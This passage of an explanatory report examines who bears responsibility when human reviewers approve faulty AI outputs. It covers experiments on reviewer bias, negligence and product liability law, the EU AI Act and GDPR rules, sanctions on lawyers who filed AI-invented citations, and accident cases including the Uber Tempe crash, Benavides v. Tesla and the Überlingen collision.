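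No participant could have prevented the last crash, whether they had one action available or six. Those with several actions therefore felt responsible for something they couldn't have changed, although they may not have known they couldn't. An employer could exploit this by adding a useless second button to make reviewers feel responsible without giving them more control. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they shouldn't legally count as human oversight.

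The single-action group also made the best decisions, as expected, since the only available action was the right one. Cutting six actions to four or two didn't improve accuracy. In this task, limiting supervisors to one action made the drone safer but also made them feel less responsible.

Participants with one action decided faster, but they also had less to decide, so the experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible makes people less careful. To test that, researchers would need to have the AI sometimes leave only a wrong action available, and see whether participants with little choice were slower to notice that it was wrong.

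### Fear of blame or trust in the AI?

A reviewer who approves a mistaken AI output may be protecting themselves or may believe the AI. Either explanation could fit the experiment that Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a piece of student work. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had.

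The starting grade was always 5, which was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, a checklist showed four correct answers out of five, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, it showed only one, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was off by 3 points.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average gap was about 1.6 points with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. Those averages differ by about 14%, but after adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label made the gap 22% larger. When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.8 points for the AI and 1.9 for the colleague, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

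Goulas and colleagues favour an explanation based on trust. After grading, teachers rated whoever had set the original grade on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility. In the harsh version, ratings of ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect, and ratings of responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says people read strictness as competence.

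One weakness of this explanation is that the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, though by less than when it was lenient. If they thought the AI was less able, it is hard to see why they would trust its grade more. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as calling this gap between what teachers said and did the most surprising finding. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so some may have chosen them to fit the grade they had just given.

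Fear of blame could also explain why the AI label mattered for harsh grades but made little difference for lenient ones. Students and parents complain about grades that are too low, and a teacher can answer that the system set the grade. They rarely complain about grades that are too high, so the teacher doesn't need an excuse for those. The responsibility ratings might fit this explanation too, since a teacher who holds the AI accountable for a grade may feel less answerable for it.

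But the grades in the survey had no consequences, so the teachers had no complaints to fear. At most, they might have been avoiding blame out of habit from work. The researchers didn't ask what teachers thought would happen if they got a grade wrong, so the experiment neither directly supports fear of blame as an explanation nor rules it out. In a follow-up, researchers could tell some teachers how often the AI makes mistakes, and tell others that they will have to defend the final grade to the student's parents. The error rate should matter more if the cause is trust, and the meeting with the parents should matter more if it is fear of blame.

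The two causes need different remedies. Training reviewers and telling them the AI system's error rates may help those who overestimate it. These measures will do much less for a pharmacist who already thinks the AI is probably wrong but approves its dose because doing so is safer for her.

To reduce defensive approvals, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. In a borderline case, the judge could then use what they had learned in court without risking the extra penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. The judge would lose some information, but in their model decisions can still be better overall. This wouldn't help when a confident prediction is wrong, because the judge would still see the recommendation and face the extra penalty for a mistake made against it.

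## Who is legally liable: the reviewer, the employer or the developer?

When an AI output harms someone, a court may order the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the company that built the system to pay damages. Suppose the pharmacist's dosing system recommends the usual dose of an antibiotic that damages hearing if it builds up in the body. The patient's kidneys are failing and can't clear the drug. The pharmacist has ten seconds to decide and no kidney results, so she approves the dose, and the patient loses most of his hearing. The hospital set the ten-second limit. The developer knew that the system did badly with kidney patients but left this out of the manual.

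The patient can sue all three, and winning against one doesn't stop him from winning against another. He would have to prove that the pharmacist or the hospital was negligent, but he may only have to prove that the developer's product was defective.

### The reviewer

The pharmacist clearly owed the patient a duty of care, so the two sides would argue about whether she breached it and whether the breach caused his injury.

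Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts compare a professional defendant with an ordinary skilled member of the same profession. Inexperience is therefore no excuse, and any special knowledge counts against the defendant. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and he suffered severe injuries. He lost his case because a responsible body of doctors accepted the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that an accepted practice must also have a logical basis. American courts similarly look at what a competent member of the profession would have done with the resources available.

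The pharmacist could argue that no competent colleague would have caught the error in ten seconds without the kidney results. The patient could reply that a competent pharmacist would have refused to approve doses she couldn't check. If most pharmacists who use such systems approve the doses anyway, *Bolam* helps the pharmacist. But a court could decide that it is illogical to approve such a dangerous drug without knowing how well the patient's kidneys work, however many pharmacists do it.

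The patient also has to prove that better care would probably have saved his hearing, which he couldn't do if his records were wrong too.

Berz thinks a doctor who follows an AI system has a good initial defence if an official body has endorsed the system, such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The defence weakens if the doctor uses the system outside its intended scope, ignores a warning in the manual or overlooks other evidence that contradicts the result. When a mistake could be fatal and the system gives no understandable reason for its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further. Relying on a tool meant to speed up the work is riskier than relying on one meant to improve diagnosis.

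Berz argues that rejecting an AI system's advice isn't negligent merely because the system is more accurate on average. A system can do well on average but badly for some groups of patients, and doctors can't reasonably defer to advice they can't question. In Berz's view, doctors could have a duty to follow the advice only if the system had regulatory and institutional approval, suited the patient, and gave reasons a clinician could understand. Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a good clinical reason. This standard is more lenient toward doctors who override AI than the mock jurors in the brain-bleed case were, but it is a proposal for how courts should decide, which judges may not adopt.

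Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which the court judged the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. A court might do the same if a hospital deleted the log of what its pharmacist saw.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and give a reason other than "the system said so". The review also cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Until courts decide such cases, most statements about how the law treats doctors who use AI are predictions based on older cases.

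### Physicians who accept or reject AI advice

The best-known prediction is the 2019 analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen, which Ridley describes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They considered eight situations under US law, which differ in whether the AI recommends the standard treatment or a nonstandard one, whether its advice is right, and whether the physician follows it or gives the other treatment.

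| AI's advice | Physician's decision | If the AI was right | If the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept | No harm, no liability | Harm, but probably no liability |
| Standard | Reject | Harm, and probably liability | No harm, no liability |
| Nonstandard | Accept | No harm, no liability | Harm, and probably liability |
| Nonstandard | Reject | Harm, but probably no liability | No harm, no liability |

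The physician is probably liable in only two of the eight situations. In both, the physician gave a nonstandard treatment that harmed the patient, and it makes no difference what the AI recommended. Physicians are therefore safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Price and colleagues point out that this wastes the AI's advice when it is better than ordinary practice.

HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* reports a prediction that courts would accept AI advice as a defence for nonstandard treatment well before they held physicians liable for rejecting it. American malpractice law often protects a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority. Once enough good doctors follow an AI system's advice, that rule would protect others who do so, while still protecting doctors who keep to the old treatment.

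Mock jurors have been more lenient toward physicians who accepted nonstandard advice than the table predicts. Tacconelli and colleagues infer that US tort law doesn't discourage physicians from following such advice. That inference goes too far, because a real trial also has expert witnesses, and a judge can decide some cases before they reach a jury.

"Standard" in the table means standard for that particular patient. The usual dose of the antibiotic is nonstandard care for someone with failing kidneys, so the pharmacist who approved it is in the same position as a physician who accepted bad nonstandard advice, even though the dose looked ordinary on her screen.

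### The employer

Even if she loses, the pharmacist is unlikely to pay the damages herself. An employer is liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability), and a hospital has more money than she does. In theory, an English employer can reclaim the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for an accident he had caused. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

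Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital isn't automatically vicariously liable for their negligence. A patient may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that.

Vicarious liability doesn't help the patient if the reviewer did nothing wrong. If the pharmacist did as well as anyone could in ten seconds, she wasn't negligent, so the hospital isn't vicariously liable. The patient then has to show that the hospital itself was negligent in how it set up the review.

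Courts have accepted similar claims about other arrangements. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, an English hospital was split between two sites, and a senior obstetrician took more than an hour to reach a woman waiting to deliver her second twin. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable because its system for summoning help was inadequate. The patient with hearing loss could argue that a system of ten-second reviews without kidney results was also inadequate. Hand's cost-benefit test would also count against the hospital, because adding the results to the screen would have cost little compared with the harm it could prevent.

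The hospital may also have been careless in buying the system. American hospitals have to check doctors' competence before appointing them and regularly afterwards, and a patient could argue that hospitals should vet AI systems the same way. Courts might reject the comparison. They might also hesitate to make hospitals repeat a regulator's work. A New Mexico appeals court raised that concern in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants that a surgeon had chosen, and left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate them. But no regulator had set the pharmacist's ten-second limit, so the hospital couldn't defend the limit on this ground.

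### The developer

The developer may be liable for negligence because it knew about the problem with kidney patients and didn't mention it. The patient can also try a product liability claim. In the United States, product liability became a form of strict liability in the 1960s, which means the seller of a dangerously defective product has to pay for the injuries the product causes even if the seller took all possible care.

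American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of the software. The dosing system has a design defect if a safe version would have taken kidney function into account. It has a warning defect because the manual omitted a known danger.

A human reviewer's involvement can make this claim harder to win. American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, apparently because they see the software as support for a physician who makes the final decision. So the pharmacist's approval may protect the developer from liability as well as bad press, even if she had no real chance of catching the error. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) quotes the law professor Brian Sheppard as saying that software companies usually have little legal exposure in such cases, which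 leaves individual practitioners "holding the bag".

Federal approval also protects a few developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a medical device with full premarket approval is generally immune from state-law claims that the device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that reached the market by an easier route for products similar to existing ones. Nearly all medical AI devices have taken that route, so most developers don't have this immunity.

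Contracts between the hospital and the developer can also shift liability long before a case gets to court (Medical Economics, 2025). For example, the hospital might have promised to cover the developer's losses if a clinician approves a bad output. Such a promise doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the developer, but it changes who pays in the end.

### Dividing the bill

When several parties are at fault, American juries usually assign each a percentage of the blame. They have no formula for this, but many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, under which jurors consider how risky each party's conduct was, whether the party knew about the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. The pharmacist was closest to the harm but knew the least about the risk. The developer knew about the danger and said nothing, which would count heavily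 against it.

Suppose the jury values the patient's losses at $1 million and puts 10% of the fault on the pharmacist, 40% on the hospital and 50% on the developer. The hospital has to pay the pharmacist's share as well as its own, so it owes $500,000. The developer owes the other $500,000, but it has gone bankrupt.

The patient's compensation then depends on where he lives:

- Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The patient gets $500,000.
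- Under joint and several liability, he can collect everything from any one of them. The hospital pays $1 million and can try to recover half from the bankrupt developer.
- California uses both rules. If $600,000 of the loss is for care and lost earnings and $400,000 is for suffering, the hospital pays all of the first amount and half of the second, or $800,000.

Because the percentages must add up to 100, raising the reviewer's share lowers someone else's. In the earlier invented example, a pharmacist got two-thirds of the blame when working with an AI system and half when working with a human colleague. If jurors assigned percentages to match, the difference on a $1 million claim would be about $167,000, which the hospital would probably pay and the developer would save.

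### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have dealt with many more lawyers than doctors who approved a bad AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief without checking it. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the brief cited seven cases that didn't exist. The judge in *Mata* fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they act as gatekeepers who must make sure their filings are accurate.

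Lawyers had a duty to check their court filings long before generative AI. By signing a document for a US federal court, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered making lawyers also certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the text. It dropped the idea because it decided the existing rules were enough.

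*Fletcher* came before the same court in February 2026. A lawyer was appealing a penalty for failing to investigate a client's claims, and his colleague Heather Hersh filed a brief that contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors. When the judges asked for an explanation, Hersh blamed public legal databases and at first didn't mention AI. They ordered her to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the brief and for not being forthcoming. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

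Other penalties in 2026 varied a great deal:

- In February, another federal appeals court fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent its order to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).
- In June, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, as Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports. He admitted that he hadn't verified the AI's research, according to Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*.
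- A third federal appeals court made two lawyers pay more than $100,000 for invented cases and misrepresentations, according to Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals issues six figure sanctions*.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counts more than 220 such cases in US federal courts in the first three months of the year.

Some judges also expect opposing lawyers to catch the mistake. ABA Journal describes a California dog custody dispute in which one party's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing they were fake and did nothing to stop them reaching the trial court, which also missed them. An appeals court imposed penalties in March 2026.

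These lawyers have a much weaker excuse than the pharmacist. A lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a cited case exists, and usually has time to do so before the court deadline. A lawyer who signs a filing also owes the court a personal legal duty and cannot pass it on to a software company.

But a sanction punishes misconduct whether or not anyone suffered a loss, and it doesn't compensate the client. A client who lost because of the fake citations would have to sue the lawyer for negligence and show that real research would probably have won the case. The developer isn't a party when judges sanction a lawyer, so these decisions don't settle whether it should share the cost.

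### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what organisations must do for reviewers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices. It places duties on the system's provider (roughly, the developer) and on its deployer. An employee who oversees the system has no separate duty under the Act.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and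 keep its logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The hospital could be in breach of Article 26. Its pharmacist has the authority to reject a dose, but with only ten seconds to check it and no kidney results, she lacks the support to use that authority well. The developer could be in breach of Article 14 because it hid a limitation that she needed to understand.

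Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit and law enforcement as examples. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, which could be a medical device, have until 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

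The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it makes developers responsible for dealing with automation bias, when they are the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The bias can come from a system's design, a reviewer's motivation or the organisation the reviewer works in. For example, a developer can put a warning on the pharmacist's screen, but only the hospital can give her more than ten seconds to review the output.

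Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness of bias is enough, and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly. Enforcement would be hard either way, because to show that a reviewer was biased, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

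A warning about automation bias could hurt the reviewer in court, because the developer might argue that she relied on the system too much despite being warned. The duty to make reviewers aware of this bias is supposed to help them question the system's outputs, but a reviewer can't act on the warning if she has no time to check those outputs.

The Act doesn't itself entitle the injured patient to compensation, though national law may. Berz notes that German law allows damages when someone breaks a rule meant to protect people like the victim. If a court treated a deployer's duty under the Act as such a rule, breaking it could help establish the hospital's liability.

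### When a human merely adopts a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each output. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

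The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score was produced, and the bank wouldn't know.

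So an approval doesn't turn a score into a human decision if the reviewer almost always adopts the score. The ruling puts the legal duties on the company that produces the score, not on the bank clerk. It doesn't specify how often a reviewer must disagree. A low override rate alone wouldn't prove much, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when the system is good.

### The new European rule on defective software

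The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive. A developer is liable for a defect without proof of negligence.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows the defect or the link is likely.

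The most useful rule for the patient may be that the developer's liability stays the same even if someone else contributed to the harm. If the dosing system was defective, the developer owes him full compensation even if the pharmacist was careless. The developer can then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The patient is better off than in an American state with several liability, where the developer owes less for each percentage point of fault that jurors assign to the pharmacist.

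The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help the person the bank refused. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A dosing system that the hospital bought in 2025 generally stays under the old rules.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that someone's negligence led to a harmful AI output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal had a limited effect on reviewers, because the proposal wasn't meant for cases in which an AI only gives advice and a human then acts on it. The Commission thought such cases were no harder to prove than ordinary negligence claims. Berz disagrees, because doctors often can't tell when an AI system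 is relying on a misleading pattern in its data.

### American laws on AI defences and human review

In the United States, judges still make most of the law on AI and injuries, but some states have added rules. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

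The law doesn't create a new kind of liability. The patient still has to prove his claim, for example by showing a lack of ordinary care, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as the state's general basis for liability. Defendants can dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault.

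Under AB 316, the dosing system's developer can't tell a California jury that nobody is to blame because the system chose the dose by itself. The developer can still argue that the pharmacist should have caught the error, and the law may give defendants more reason to blame the reviewer. The same rule applies to the pharmacist, since she "used" the system, but she can argue that the developer knew about the problem and the hospital gave her no time to check the dose.

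Other states require a human to review certain outputs:

- Texas requires healthcare providers to review AI outputs before relying on them. Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare* gives the penalties as $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.
- Since July 2026, Arizona has required a health insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

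Such laws can help an injured person, because in many states breaking a safety law is itself evidence of negligence. They can also make the reviewer the obvious defendant. The Arizona rule requires more than human approval, so a director who only adopts the software's answer hasn't complied.

California's privacy regulator has defined a real review in more detail. Under its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must treat the decision as automated. The pharmacist who took ten seconds would fail the requirement to analyse the output with other information.

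### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Developers and deployers may also argue that the person who received an output should have checked it. A Munich court rejected that argument on 28 May 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. The overviews had falsely linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), neither the sources cited in the overviews nor the other links displayed supported the connection, and the first source didn't mention the publishers.

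German courts have long treated a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that an overview is Google's own statement, because the system composes new text, which in this case included claims found in none of the sources. They added that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims.

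Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that the overview read as a complete statement with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to verify every answer.

The court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. Connor reports in Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that Germany's highest civil court may also rule on the wider issue soon, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a related case.

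Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. Schneier (2026) similarly argues in *AI and Liability* that a company that would be liable for summaries by human writers shouldn't escape liability by using AI instead. On this view, a hospital that sent patients AI-written advice couldn't excuse a mistake by saying that the patients could have looked up the correct information.

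But the ruling doesn't free a reviewer inside a firm from the duty to check. Google's users didn't work for Google and nobody had asked them to verify anything, whereas checking doses is part of a pharmacist's job and her professional duty to the patient. The false statements harmed the publishers, who never had a chance to stop them, rather than the users. The hospital patient is in the same position as the publishers. He can cite the ruling when the hospital blames the machine, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the damages between the hospital, the pharmacist and the developer.

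The pharmacist's lawyer might still use part of the Munich court's reasoning. If the developer sold the system as a way to save time, it is harder for the developer to argue later that she should have verified every dose from scratch. A court could reject the comparison, since the Munich judges were deciding whether Google had to stop repeating a false statement, and a German court can order that without finding that anyone was careless.

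## How has responsibility fallen after real accidents and disputes?

The pharmacist and her hospital are invented, and courts have decided very few real cases like theirs. But people have supervised automated systems for decades, and some of the resulting accidents and disputes ended in a conviction, a payment or a resignation. The result often depended on who was still alive, who had already settled, and whether the case went to a prosecutor or a civil jury.

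### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. As a reviewer, she approved the car's actions whenever she did not intervene.

The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

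- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The software detected Herzberg. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.
- **3.9 seconds:** The car came out of a bend, and Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look.
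- **1.2 seconds:** The software registered that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard after that if braking could only soften the crash.
- **About 1 second:** Vasquez looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, on a lit road with nothing blocking the view. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

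Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until the autumn before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events. Uber then had the driver log them too, which sometimes meant looking away from the road to use a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The ones they did watch, over about ten months, showed 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

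The NTSB also notes that people are very bad at watching for failures in an automated system, and worse when the system rarely fails. Uber could therefore have foreseen that some drivers would stop paying attention. Yet it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to avoid interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's own braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

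The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign fault, so these findings don't rank blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her short letter and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

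Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The settlement removed the chance of a court setting a precedent on liability for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2018). Uber also ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

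Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had enough time to prevent the crash and a clear duty to watch the road, so she wasn't blamed for something beyond her control. But the managers who removed the second employee had months to consider the risk, and no court examined their decision.

### A distracted driver in Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to weigh the company's conduct against the driver's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend,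 Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- software to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. After the trial, Tesla (2025) maintained that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there.

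McGee was partly driving the car himself, so he was more than a reviewer who failed to step in. Even so, in August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on him.

According to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla was ordered to pay $19.47 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury found McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla, and Florida makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so the jury must have valued the losses at about $129 million in total. It still ordered Tesla to pay $242.57 million, nearly double that value, because the punitive damages were against Tesla alone.

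McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. His 67% share of the responsibility therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed without increasing what he had to pay. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

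The outcomes for Uber and Tesla aren't directly comparable, because prosecutors decided one and a civil jury decided the other. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury needs only to find that something is more likely than not. The jury could also split the fault, whereas prosecutors had to decide whether to charge each party. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial instead of settling, jurors might have put much of the fault on Uber.

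### The Überlingen collision

In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a crew overrode a machine that was right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev airliner with dozens of schoolchildren on board were approaching each other at the same height. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions for avoiding them. The two units coordinate, so if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend.

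Peter Nielsen, an air traffic controller in Zurich, noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the crew received a TCAS instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but Nielsen repeated his instruction to descend and they continued down. The Boeing's crew were also descending, because they were following TCAS.

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the one from TCAS, and no way to find out which was right. Nielsen, the controller, couldn't help them because his screen didn't show the TCAS instructions to either crew.

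Germany's accident investigation bureau reported in 2004 that the immediate causes were Nielsen noticing the conflict too late and the crew descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the international rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew therefore had written support for their decision, much like a physician who rejects an AI system's unusual advice and gives the standard treatment.

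The bureau also criticised Skyguide, the company that employed Nielsen. For years, its managers had tolerated one controller resting on quiet nights while the other worked alone. That night Nielsen was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus in to land. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning of possible collisions, and the main telephone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to him.

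In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed Nielsen at his home. In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received 12-month suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee was fined. The court acquitted four others. Skyguide compensated many of the families, and some also won damages in Spain from the American companies that made TCAS.

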